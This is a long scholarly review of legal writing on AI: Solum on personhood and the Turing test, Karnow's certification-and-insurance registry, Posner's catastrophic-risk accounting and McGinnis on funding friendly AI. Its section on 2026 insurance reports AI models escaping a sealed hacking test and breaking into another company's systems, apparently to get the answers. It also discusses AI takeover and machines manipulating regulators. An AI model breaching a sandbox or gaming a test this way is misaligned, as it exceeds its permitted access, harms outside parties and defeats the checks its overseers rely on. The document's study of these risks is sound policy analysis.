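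The criticism is right, but Solum had already accepted much of it. He wrote that constitutional rights were too serious a matter to settle by "a parlor game". In the trial he imagined, the test is one piece of evidence, and each side could call a philosopher to testify about it. An AI that failed the test because it had never baked a cake might still deserve basic liberties, though one that did not understand its own situation might not.

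Solum relied on the test more heavily in the trustee case. He argued that any AI able to pass it would be more than competent to be a trustee, because the questioner could always ask about something like the Russian bonds and would soon notice a bad answer. Recent experiments count against this. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave people five minutes to exchange messages with a human and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang, the questioners took it for the human 73% of the time. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a model could pass without facing anything like the questions Solum had in mind.

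With minimal instructions, the same model won only 36% of its games. The fuller instructions changed how it presented itself, but it is hard to believe they gave it a mind. A court that treated passing the test as strong evidence of personhood would be relying on how well the model played a part.

The result also depends on how the experimenters run the test. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges playing in Finnish identified the human correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16. But in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely with an older model, and that model, GPT-4, fooled only one participant. Moussa and Windle counted the 1960s program Eliza as having passed because it fooled its programmer's secretary. Jones and Bergen's questioners picked Eliza over the human in 23% of games. A court would need to know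 who asked the questions, and for how long, before relying on a pass.

A more serious problem for Solum's position is Chesterman's point that people readily attribute feelings and a moral sense to machines that have eyes, a voice or a name. Solum expected daily experience with AIs to inform the jury, but companies shape much of that experience. A company could make a simple product seem hurt when its owner switched it off, or train a much more sophisticated one to deny that it felt anything. Jurors who had lived with either product would be influenced by the company's choice. The answer would then have to depend more on the science of the mind, which Solum admitted could not yet provide one.

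### Dangerous machines and their makers

Solum wrote very little about the dangers of AI. He mentioned the argument that AIs might be cleverer than people and effectively immortal, and might "take over" if they became legal persons. He called this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, illustrated it with the film *Terminator 2* and found it hard to take seriously. The danger seemed remote to him, and if it were real, he wrote, the solution would be not to create such machines, so the danger would not be an argument against making them legal persons.

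That reply is too quick, because by the time an AI can file a lawsuit, somebody has already created it and the court has to decide what to do next. An AI that won its case under the Thirteenth Amendment would have no owner, and perhaps nobody would have the authority to modify it or switch it off. Moussa and Windle's plan for correcting an AI that misbehaves depends on somebody having that authority, so the AI's legal status could matter a great deal if it were dangerous.

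Solum also did not ask who would stop people from creating dangerous AIs, and he proposed no licence, safety test or agency to inspect the work. This is understandable in an essay about whether machines can think, but the most cited early article on AI and legal personhood therefore contains almost nothing about regulating the people who build AI. John McGinnis, who cited it in 2010, was much more concerned with that question.

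Moussa and Windle discussed an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Good had described in 1965. They still thought it unlikely that people would let robots turn into killers, partly because many scholars accepted Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, though scholars' acceptance of the laws does not ensure that robots will be built to follow them.

In a 2026 chapter, Chesterman addresses what Solum left out. He points out that licences and lawsuits work only if the state can make people obey, and that a machine far more intelligent than its regulators might evade them or manipulate people into helping it. He considers a law against building self-aware or self-replicating machines, which is similar to Solum's advice not to create dangerous machines. Such a law might only drive the work underground or abroad, and its drafters would have to define how closely a machine may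 resemble a human mind.

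## Certify AI agents and compensate without proof of fault: Karnow, 1996

Solum had suggested that an AI trustee could buy insurance against its own mistakes. Four years later Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, built a scheme around a similar idea in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He asked who should pay when programs written by many different people cause an accident together, leaving aside whether machines can think. He thought courts would have no sensible way to decide, so he proposed a registry that would certify programs in advance and compensate victims without determining who was at fault.

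Karnow had in mind software agents, which are programs that their owners send out to work on other people's computers, for instance to find and book a flight. "Agent" here does not mean a representative in the legal sense. Karnow expected these programs to work together in large, changing groups, often without their owners knowing where they were or which other agents they had interacted with.

### Errors that nobody can test for

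Karnow thought the courts could handle some computer accidents. An expert system does one job within known limits, and if somebody uses a program for diagnosing car engines to diagnose a patient, the patient knows whom to sue. He worried about a newer kind of program, modelled on the work of cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that handles an unfamiliar problem by finding an analogy with a familiar one. Such a program has to be free to try unlikely analogies, or it will miss the good ones, so it will occasionally settle on a terrible one. Karnow called these choices "pathological" but did not regard them as bugs, because a programmer who made them impossible would also make the program useless.

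Testing would not find them all either. Karnow borrowed a calculation about a very simple program with 20 commands that can run in any order. Such a program has 400 possible sequences of two commands and about 10 trillion of ten. Testing every ten-command sequence, at one per second, would take over 300,000 years. Agents would be even harder to test because each would run on machines and alongside other agents that its author had never seen.

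### Alef and the crash

Karnow's hypothetical system, Alef, controls air traffic. Its agents run on aircraft, airport vehicles and satellites, and in control towers. Aircraft makers, radar makers, pilots and controllers wrote some of the agents, and Alef writes others as needed. In an emergency, it can take over a plane's controls.

Suppose Alef learns that collision warnings go off long before a collision is likely, and starts routing planes closer to obstacles. A plane hits a mountain. The passengers' families can sue the people who built and ran the system, but they have to show that somebody should have foreseen this type of harm. Karnow thought they would fail, because nobody could have predicted Alef's particular misjudgment. He thought courts should treat it as a superseding cause, an event so unexpected that it relieves the people who acted earlier of responsibility, as courts have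 sometimes done with storms and fog. Engineers could have given Alef a fixed rule about how close planes can fly to mountains, but only if they had known it needed one, and with enough fixed rules Alef would lose the judgment that made it worth using.

Suing the software would not help, since it has no money and is not a legal person. In 1994 Karnow had outlined a way to make "electronic personalities" legal persons, but he said it did not solve the problem of causation. A court still could not identify a proximate cause, because a great many agents contributed to the crash, some have since changed or disappeared, and a judge has no policy reason to blame one more than another.

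Karnow's argument about picking out a cause is better than his argument about foresight. Under the rule as he states it, a defendant must have foreseen the type of harm, and a crash is the most obvious type of harm an air traffic system can cause. A court could hold Alef's operator responsible even though nobody had predicted the chain of errors. His real-world example is also weak. A disk controller that usually worked well had begun to corrupt data under new operating systems, including IBM's OS/2, and he wrote that no reasonable person would have predicted the cause. But according to the news item in his footnote, the flaw was discovered in 1994, and a software patch had corrected it until the latest version of OS/2 disabled the patch.

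Courts can sometimes assign liability even when the cause of an injury is uncertain. In a 1948 California case, two people fired guns and one of them, nobody knew which, wounded the plaintiff. The court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. In a later case about the drug DES, the court divided the damages among manufacturers by market share. Karnow argued that these rulings only shift the burden of proof, so a defendant who can show that he did not cause the injury still avoids liability. The rulings would also be of limited use in a case involving Alef, because all its agents may have contributed to the injury and perhaps none of their authors was careless.

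A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by making whoever runs Alef pay for every crash. But Karnow feared that legislators who did not understand the technology would pass extravagant laws and frighten developers away. His argument is strongest for networks where agents with different owners meet by chance and there is no operator to hold liable.

In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), Karnow still thought that negligence and strict liability would probably both be insufficient for autonomous robots, again because the harm they caused would be hard to foresee. He did speculate about how ordinary tort law might one day cover them. F. Patrick Hubbard, by contrast, defended ordinary liability law.

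### How the Turing Registry would work

Karnow named his registry after one in William Gibson's science-fiction novel *Neuromancer*. A developer who had written a travel-booking agent, for example, would submit it for inspection. The registry would assess how likely the agent was to deal with systems outside travel, whether it contained a virus, how well it obeyed remote instructions, how quickly it would cancel itself on reaching another network, and what it could decide without supervision.

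The registry would then quote a premium. Karnow wanted the premium to rise with the agent's intelligence, meaning its creativity and its ability to handle many different situations. An agent that could interact with a national power grid or a nuclear plant's controls would cost a great deal to certify. Once the developer had paid, the registry would embed a unique encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines and hotels would admit only certified agents, so developers would have to get a certificate even if no law required it.

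A certified agent will eventually do something disastrous. Karnow imagined one that reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. The registry would pay for the damage on the sole condition that a certified agent was a cause in fact. In the Alef crash, payment would not depend on which agent had misjudged the distance or whether anyone should have foreseen the error.

Ordinary insurance, by contrast, depends on the causal questions that Karnow wanted to avoid. A liability policy pays only after the victim has established a claim against the policyholder. Even a policy that covers a company's own losses has exclusions, such as for deliberate acts, and when several things contributed to a loss, the insurer and the company argue about which was the proximate cause.

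Intelligence is a doubtful basis for the premium. A simple agent that controls the gates of a dam could do far more damage than a clever one that can only book hotels. A more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes. Several of the registry's questions are about what the agent can access and whether people can stop it, which would be a better basis for the premium.

### An illustration with invented numbers

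An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The following figures are invented.

| | Travel-booking agent | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Size of the loss | $200,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss each year | $200 | $10,000 |

Suppose the registry certifies 100,000 booking agents and charges developers the expected loss of $200 per agent each year. It collects $20 million a year and can expect about 100 claims, costing $20 million in total. If the agents fail independently, the number of claims will rarely fall outside 70 to 130, so a reserve of $6 million will cover nearly any shortfall.

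Now the registry adds 100 power-grid agents at $10,000 each, which brings in another $1 million a year. The chance that any of them fails in a given year is about 1 in 10,000, and a single failure costs $10 billion, so the premiums match the expected loss. But it would take 10,000 years of those premiums to cover one failure. A failure would bankrupt the registry and leave the hotels' ordinary claims unpaid too. Even at ten times the price, covering one failure would take 1,000 years of premiums.

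The registry would also have to guess the probability of a disaster. It can learn how often booking agents fail by counting claims, but there are no claims to count for a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, the right premium would be $1 million instead of $10,000, and many years without an accident would be consistent with either probability.

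Even the booking agents are safe to insure only if they fail independently. If all 100,000 shared a flaw that made them all fail once in 1,000 years, the expected loss would still be $200 a year for each agent, but the insurer would face $20 billion in claims at once.

### The limits Karnow saw

Karnow admitted that the registry would not end lawsuits. Companies would sue it over unpaid claims, and a programmer whose agent it rejected might sue for restraint of trade. He considered most of these ordinary contract disputes that courts could handle. A more serious gap was that the system would not cover some victims. If Alef took electricity from the houses near an airport, the residents would have no certified site and possibly no claim. Karnow expected this gap to shrink as computer networks spread through the economy and the power company became a certified site too. That would help the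 power company more than its customers, since he also suggested that the registry might pay only for immediate damage to networks and the machines they control.

Karnow also accepted that checking agents would be difficult. He argued that the registry only had to estimate how likely an agent was to behave dangerously over the long run, not prove it reliable. He left engineers to work out how to make this estimate, although the whole price list depends on it.

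Karnow worked hardest on the problem of tracing agents. An agent may rewrite itself or send pieces of itself to other machines, and a copied piece of code looks exactly like the original. He compared certifying such a program to nailing jelly to a wall, and proposed certifying the messages instead. Every message from a certified agent would carry an encrypted tag, and the receiving computer would reject any message without one. He took the idea from viruses, which mutate constantly but keep part of their genetic sequence.

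The tags show which agents were let in, but not which of them caused the damage. This hardly matters with a single registry, because it pays whichever of its agents was involved. But Karnow mentioned that the registry might have competitors. If agents from three registries contributed to a crash, the registries would have to divide the bill, and they would again be arguing about which cause was responsible.

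### Losses too large for any pool

Karnow briefly suggested that a registry might limit what it paid for each agent, site or event. A limit would keep the registry in business at the victims' expense. With a limit of $50 million per event, the victims of the $10 billion power failure would receive half a percent of their losses.

Insurers have faced this problem before, with nuclear power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank report, describes how private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the federal government backed the plants' liability. The report supports a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but expresses doubt that the nuclear model would fit without major changes. The United States has roughly a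 hundred commercial reactors under one agency, and an accident happens in one place. By contrast, thousands of unrelated companies may use the same AI model, so one defect could cause losses at all of them at once, as with the shared flaw in the booking agents.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates. For the worst cases, including loss of control over an AI, it proposes alternatives such as a fund jointly owned by developers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens. An essay in AI Frontiers suggests borrowing an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from imagined attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This would improve estimates of the size of an AI disaster,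 but not of its probability.

These arrangements would do little good if people permanently lost control of an AI, because there might be nobody left to pay compensation or receive it. The registry's useful power against that danger would be to refuse a certificate before the agent was released. Karnow mentioned refusals mainly as a possible cause of lawsuits and gave no rule for deciding when an agent was too dangerous to certify at any price.

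### Which parts are on sale in 2026

Testing, certification and insurance are being combined again, almost as Karnow described. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which aimed to provide all three for AI agents. In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), a company that makes AI voices, announced the first insurance policy for voice agents based on AIUC's standard, after a certification process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. LRQA, an assurance firm that works with the standard, describes thousands of further simulated attacks every quarter. Repeated testing partly addresses Karnow's worry about agents that change after certification, because each round tests the agent in its current form.

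Since June 2026, companies with the AIUC certificate have also been able to show a trustmark in the public online registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. A customer can look the company up there, whereas Karnow's certificate travelled with the agent's messages so that another computer could check it automatically. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a scheme closer to Karnow's. It would give every registered agent a unique identifier and require a surety bond, a guarantee of payment, at the highest of three levels. Like Karnow, Werbach wants the scheme to work without a government mandate.

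The refusal to deal with uncertified agents, which was supposed to make Karnow's scheme enforce itself, is largely missing. Such refusal can be very effective in other industries. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, CSIS notes, and when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply.

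But software, unlike a tanker coming into port, can sometimes enter unnoticed. CSIS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. A certificate rule would not have stopped them, because they did not request access. Contrary to what Karnow expected, the cause was not lost among countless anonymous agents, as it was in Alef, because OpenAI acknowledged within five days that the models were its own. Hugging Face's difficulty was that it had no contract with OpenAI, which had not agreed to its request for $100 million worth of computing for community defences.

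Newer proposals also set the premium differently. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes tying it to safety standards and certification, and suggests making insurance compulsory, as it is for drivers. A developer could then lower the premium by making an agent safer, without making it less intelligent.

Karnow's registry would have less reason to be lenient than a certifier that provides no insurance, because it would have to pay for the accidents of any agent it certified too easily. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 under which the state may approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems, and a certificate will help a company in court without fully protecting it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers typically choose and pay their certifiers under such schemes, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. Karnow's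 design only partly avoids this problem, because developers would pay his registry too.

Only some AI insurance pays without proof of fault. The insurer Munich Re has a policy that pays when an AI system's performance falls below an agreed level, so the customer does not have to show that anybody was careless. Another insurer, Testudo, ties its cover to litigation, and so keeps the link to the courts that Karnow wanted to remove. Karnow's diagnosis has become fairly common among legal scholars. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, by Geistfeld, reports that many now think it will usually be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect when AI causes harm, because nobody can see how the system reached its decision. The mainstream view is that the companies distributing AI should therefore be strictly liable and carry insurance, though Geistfeld thinks the reasoning behind this view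 is biased towards that answer.

The amounts on offer are small. CSIS gives limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer for the specialist insurers, and about $300 million for OpenAI's own cover. Most large insurers are moving away from covering AI, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude it from standard business policies. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses that use AI agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, presents it as a way to fill the gap these exclusions leave. One exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It would let the insurer refuse a claim because an agent was involved in the accident, which Karnow thought should be enough for the victim to be paid.

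## Superintelligent machines as one catastrophic risk among many: Posner, 2004

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who had earlier taught law at the University of Chicago, asked how much a society should spend to prevent events that are very unlikely but could kill most or all of its people. He tried to put a monetary value on human extinction. Karnow's registry would also have had to price disasters that had never happened, but Karnow left engineers to work out how.

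Posner analysed four dangers in depth: asteroid strikes, an accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. He discussed superintelligent machines only briefly.

### Robots and wild salmon

Stone (2005) summarises Posner's discussion of AI in *Anti-Prognostication*, a law review note on the book. Posner observed that chess imitates war, and thought that robots several generations later might be able to defeat any country in a real war. He compared people to wild salmon, which genetically modified salmon might displace if they escaped. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review in Mises Daily, quotes him as writing that the winning robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

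Posner also did not expect much from the best outcome of rapid scientific progress. David Friedman had suggested that such progress might turn people into nearly immortal "near-gods". Posner replied that this could itself count as extinction, since we think of early hominids as having died out rather than as having become us.

According to *The Big One*, by the law professor Parson (2007), Posner nevertheless set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. He treated self-replicating nanomachines the same way. He thought the obstacle to building a computer as capable as a human brain was software, not hardware.

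### The price of extinction

Posner's method is easiest to follow in the accelerator case. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the matter of the early universe. Before it opened in 2000, some people worried that a collision might create a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, writes that he knows of no professional physicist who is truly worried about such a disaster. He points out that cosmic rays have bombarded the moon for billions of years without destroying it.

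To compare the danger with the benefits, Posner put a dollar value on human extinction. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If somebody would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the implied value is $7 million, which was about the usual American estimate. Posner used only $50,000 per life, partly because most people are much poorer than Americans and partly because people tend to ignore extremely small risks. He then doubled the world population of 6 billion as a rough allowance for future generations, which brought the total to $600 trillion.

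His guess for the chance of a strangelet disaster was 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying this by $600 trillion gives an expected cost of $60 million a year. Stone sets out Posner's full accounts for the collider's planned ten years, with later sums discounted at 3% a year:

| | Present value |
|---|---|
| Benefits, at $250 million a year | $2.1 billion |
| Construction | $600 million |
| Running costs | $1.1 billion |
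| Expected cost of extinction | $500 million |
| Benefits minus all costs | –$100 million |

Without the last cost, the collider would have come out $400 million ahead. Posner concluded that it should close, at least temporarily.

Small changes in the guesses reverse this answer. One group of physicists had put the chance of disaster at no more than about 1 in 500 million a year. At that figure, the expected cost of extinction falls to about $10 million over the ten years, and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. Parson calculates that using a more conventional value of life would multiply the cost of extinction by 40 to 100, which would make the collider fail the test by a wide margin. Posner himself called the $250 million a "wild guess".

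The $50,000 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. The philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's reasoning here "bizarre", according to Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It*, a review in Harvard's student newspaper. Parson objects that people already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, even if the value of life stays the same. At $7 million a life, a person would pay 70 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of death, but at Posner's $50,000 they would pay only half a cent.

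Posner's method also produces a strange ranking, in which the death of a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as the death of everybody. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he valued each life at $2 million because the risk was larger, at about 1 in 250,000 a year. That puts the loss at $3 quadrillion.

### Working backwards from the budget

Often nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. For these cases Posner proposed "inverse cost-benefit analysis", which he explained again in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If *C* is what a government spends each year to prevent a disaster and *L* is the loss the disaster would cause, the spending implies a yearly probability of

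*P* = *C* / *L*

A government that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 billion loss is acting as if the annual chance of that loss were 1%. If independent estimates put the chance much higher, the government may be spending too little.

NASA was spending about $3.9 million a year on cataloguing dangerous asteroids. Dividing that by the $3 quadrillion loss gives an implied chance of about 1 in 800 million, but the actual estimate was 1 in 250,000. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against bioterrorism, and Posner valued the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. Those figures implied a 1 in 500,000 chance of such an attack each year, which he thought seemed too low.

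Posner warned that such a gap is only a clue, because spending decisions should depend on how much the next dollar would achieve. Suppose $1 billion of spending has already cut an expected loss from $10 billion to $500 million. Spending another $1 billion to remove the remaining $500 million would be a waste.

Parson thought this warning did not go far enough. He showed that Posner's ratio gives the right budget only if doubling the spending always halves the probability. More generally, suppose that a 1% increase in spending reduces the probability by *a*%. The best budget, the one that minimises spending plus expected loss, then satisfies

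*C* / *L* = *a* × *P*

If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend a tenth of what Posner's formula suggests. If nothing can reduce the risk, it should spend nothing, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

More broadly, Parson thought Posner had developed the framework thinly and applied it unevenly. He found it persuasive for asteroids, where the probabilities are fairly well known and the remedy mostly requires money. For the accelerator, he thought people would really choose between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and would adjust the numbers to fit. For bioterrorism, Posner abandoned the framework and argued directly about how much liberty to give up for security. The definition of a catastrophe also varied. Climate change qualified with a permanent 20% loss of income, but Posner left machines that might exterminate humanity out of his final four risks.

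### The same sums for AI

Posner did not do these calculations for superintelligent machines. The following figures use his $600 trillion and 3% discount rate, but the probability and the budget are invented.

Suppose that in 2004 the world spent $1 million a year on preventing a disaster caused by such machines. Dividing by $600 trillion gives an implied chance of 1 in 600 million a year. Now suppose the real chance, once the machines exist, is 1 in 2 million a year. The expected cost of one year of that risk depends on when it begins:

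| When the risk begins | Expected cost of one year's risk, in today's money |
|---|---|
| Now | $300 million |
| In 30 years | about $124 million |
| In 50 years | about $68 million |

Even after a delay of 50 years, the cost is higher than the $60 million a year that Posner attributed to the collider. The two would be equal if the chance of a machine disaster were about 1 in 2.3 million a year, a little over four times his guess for the strangelet. The delay therefore matters much less than the probability, and Posner gave no probability for machines.

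These calculations do not show that anyone should have spent $68 million. Closing the collider would have eliminated its risk, but nobody in 2004 knew what spending would make a superintelligent machine safe, so in Parson's terms *a* may have been close to zero.

### Was "decades away" a good reason?

A common explanation for the neglect of AGI is its distance in time, and Posner's work on climate change offers a way to test this. He argued that if the disastrous effects of warming were safely 50 years off, it would make sense to avoid heavy costs now and wait for science to find a cheap solution. By the same reasoning, he was right not to propose expensive controls on AI in 2004.

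But Posner thought it could be worth spending money on preparation while waiting. In one of his examples, there is a 70% chance of a $1 trillion loss in 20 years, and controls costing $500 billion would prevent it. If everyone will know in ten years whether the loss is coming, and the controls will still work then, waiting is better because there is a 30% chance of never having to pay for them. Even so, it is worth spending $100 billion now to develop technology that will halve the later cost of the controls. Posner made some mistakes in the discounting, but with the correct figures the $100 billion still saves about $130 billion. Early research on AI safety would have been a similar investment at a far lower cost.

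His example also assumes that people know they are safe until a certain date. Posner dropped that assumption for abrupt warming, which could arrive early and leave no time to respond, and he favoured acting sooner against it even though nobody could assign it a probability. Superintelligent machines resemble abrupt warming more than gradual warming. Engineers can roughly project how fast computers will be in 20 years, but they can't predict when someone will find a missing idea in software, which Posner thought was the obstacle. If a machine could improve itself as Good had described in 1965, there might be little time between the first clear warning and the disaster. Posner also noted that crash programmes cost more. For example, an asteroid defence built in one year would be much more expensive than one built in ten.

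Posner usually considered dangers later in the century too. He suggested adding up the risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid over 100 years, which turns a yearly chance of 1 in 75 million into about 1 in 750,000, and thought this might justify spending several hundred million dollars or more. If a danger begins after 50 years, the same method still counts its risk for the remaining 50.

By Posner's own method, "decades away" was a good reason to postpone expensive measures but a poor reason to leave AI out of the analysis. His best defence is that attention is limited. He argued that a society needs a cutoff below which it ignores threats, and he used it to exclude comets because only about 1% as many comets as asteroids come close enough to be dangerous. But he based that exclusion on probability, and he made no similar estimate for machines. He also had space to discuss them, since the book includes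 what Parson calls a detailed and affectionate account of the film *The Matrix*.

In *Catastrophe*, a review on his investing blog, Peter McCluskey (2005) was disappointed that Posner paid so little attention to AI. He guessed that Posner saw it as an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. This may partly explain it, but Posner analysed asteroid deflection at length, and that is an engineering problem too.

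Shulman and Thornley later argued, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, including AI disasters, without any appeal to the distant future. But adding AI to the list creates a problem that Posner's method, which assesses each risk separately, does not address. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because a project that is worth its cost alone may not be worth it when considered with projects to avert the others.

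### Who would stop a dangerous experiment

Posner's most forceful proposal was a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board. In a passage Kapusta quotes, Posner asks Congress to consider requiring the board to review all research projects in certain fields, "such as nanotechnology and experimental high-energy physics". The board could forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. It would have more power than Karnow's registry, which could only refuse a certificate.

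Congress could have added AI to the list of fields. The board could then have stopped people from building a dangerous machine, a power missing from Solum's essay. But that power would have been hard to use, because AI research was much easier to hide than a collider and nobody yet knew how to recognise a dangerous program.

A review excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) lists two more institutions: a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research, and an international environmental agency. The court could have examined government-funded AI projects but not private ones. The environmental agency was for climate change and would have done nothing about AI. McCluskey mentions a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, which would probably have been the most useful of these bodies for AI in 2004 because it could have studied the danger before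 deciding what to ban.

Posner also wanted law schools to train more lawyers who were comfortable with science, which would have helped with AI as much as with physics. Kapusta, who rejected the strangelet scare, called this a splendid idea but noted that the few law students with a scientific background usually go into patent law, where the pay is good.

These proposals came from Posner's distrust of scientists who assess their own work. The collider's laboratory had chosen four physicists to review its safety, and Posner thought they had too much to gain from the experiments. He cited a suggestion by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero that one team should try to assess the danger objectively while another tried to prove that the experiments were dangerous. Kapusta replied that physicists already enjoy attacking each other's calculations, but he accepted that lawyers would reasonably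 want two opposing sides. The same arrangement would suit AI, because the people who understand a system best often work for the company building it.

Critics doubted that experts should have so much power. The review that Marginal Revolution excerpts accuses Posner of being "addicted to the rule of experts" and says few of his proposals have a realistic chance in America. McCluskey expected a science court to favour researchers. The review in Mises Daily objects that every one of Posner's remedies gives more power to the state, which it considers the greatest danger. It says that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. It proposes to stop funding the collider, noting that the US government owned it and that private investors would have had little reason to build one.

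That solution would not work for AI, because companies can profit from more capable machines and will build them without a government grant. The reviewer briefly considered a privately built collider, and conceded in a footnote that probably nobody should be allowed to run even a tiny risk of destroying the Earth, since the harm would also fall on people who had not agreed to the risk. The same exception would apply to a company building a dangerous superintelligent machine.

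## Fund friendly AI instead of regulating it: McGinnis, 2010

John McGinnis, a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that the US government should fund AI that does not endanger people instead of restricting AI research. He argued that restrictions would fail and would help the worst governments. Posner, by contrast, wanted a federal board with the power to stop dangerous research. McGinnis's 16-page essay, published online by Northwestern's law review, began with two recent New York Times articles, one about machines that might outthink people and the other about computers in war. He thought both fears were overblown and worried that they would lead to regulation.

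### The argument in six steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the essay runs as follows:

1. Strong AI is plausible.
2. A ban would fail, because states gain a military advantage from AI and nobody could verify that they had stopped.
3. AI need not inherit human drives for survival and power, because evolution did not produce it.
4. An AI might still harm people through indifference, but programmers can cure this by making it weigh human values.
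5. AI can help society judge the dangers and benefits of other technologies.
6. The government should therefore fund friendly AI instead of restricting AI research.

McGinnis claimed only that strong AI was "quite plausible", and his case had three parts. He assumed that thinking does not depend on the material that does it, a view called functionalism. He answered Searle's Chinese Room with the standard reply that the man and his rule book together understand Chinese, even though the man alone does not. He expected computer hardware to match the human brain between 2025 and 2030. Software was harder to predict, but a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and driverless cars could already navigate city traffic.

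McGinnis argued mainly against Bill Joy, a former chief technologist at Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy had called for relinquishment, or giving up research whose results might be too dangerous. He suggested that scientists and engineers take something like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis expected many of them to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. He also argued that many governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, that companies would pay people to break it, and that even a sincere scientist could not tell which discovery would bring strong AI closer.

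McGinnis argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. A treaty would need their agreement, and the world had failed to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear programmes. Cheating would also be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires a large plant and relatively few technologies, but there are many routes to strong AI, and the research "can be done in a garage". He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

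McGinnis also denied that robots would make war worse. He argued that chemical weapons don't harm robots, and that an army risking only machines can use stun guns instead of deadlier weapons. He also thought military AI would favour the United States, which he considered a benefit because he believed American power generally keeps the peace. Part of his case against American restraint depends on that belief.

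The fifth premise was about technologies other than AI. Few people at the start of the industrial age suspected that its machines might warm the planet, and McGinnis thought that newer inventions would leave much less time to notice a danger. AI could analyse the data and act as "a fire alarm". It could also calm unjustified fears and estimate the risks of different catastrophes, so that society could spend its limited money on the most serious. Posner had needed such estimates. But McGinnis accepted that AI would be useful for this even if it never exceeded human intelligence, so the benefit supports funding AI in general but is only a weak reason to fund strong AI.

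### Grants chosen by scientists

McGinnis wanted the US government to fund friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review researchers' proposals and choose those designed both to advance AI and to include appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and expand if it proved to advance the goals of friendly AI.

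McGinnis considered two alternatives to grants. The government could publish detailed requirements for a friendly AI project, but it did not know enough to write them. It could offer a prize, but prizes work best when judges can measure success, and officials had no clear description of a finished friendly AI. A grant panel needs less knowledge because it only has to decide which proposal looks most promising.

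McGinnis took the idea of friendly AI from the Singularity Institute, but he read the institute as opposing government involvement. He agreed that bans were unwise, but he thought that friendly AI might lose to less friendly versions without public money. Funding would give it "the momentum to triumph". If a friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people guard against less friendly ones.

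### Could a panel recognise friendly AI?

McGinnis's panels would have had no agreed measure of success for friendly AI. Reviewers of a cancer proposal may disagree about the method, but they agree on what recovery means, and a trial can count recovered patients. McGinnis's essay alone contains several definitions of friendly AI. He reports the Singularity Institute's aim of eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He suggests a weaker test, that AI should not harm people or limit their freedom through malevolence or stupidity. Later he asks only that it "will not autonomously decide to harm humans", a test that a missile obeying a human order could pass.

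Even without a definition, review panels could still have usefully preferred a project that made a program's decisions easier to inspect over one with no safeguards. But to decide whether to expand the funding programme, the government would need to measure progress towards friendly AI, and McGinnis had doubted that prizes would work because nobody could measure that progress.

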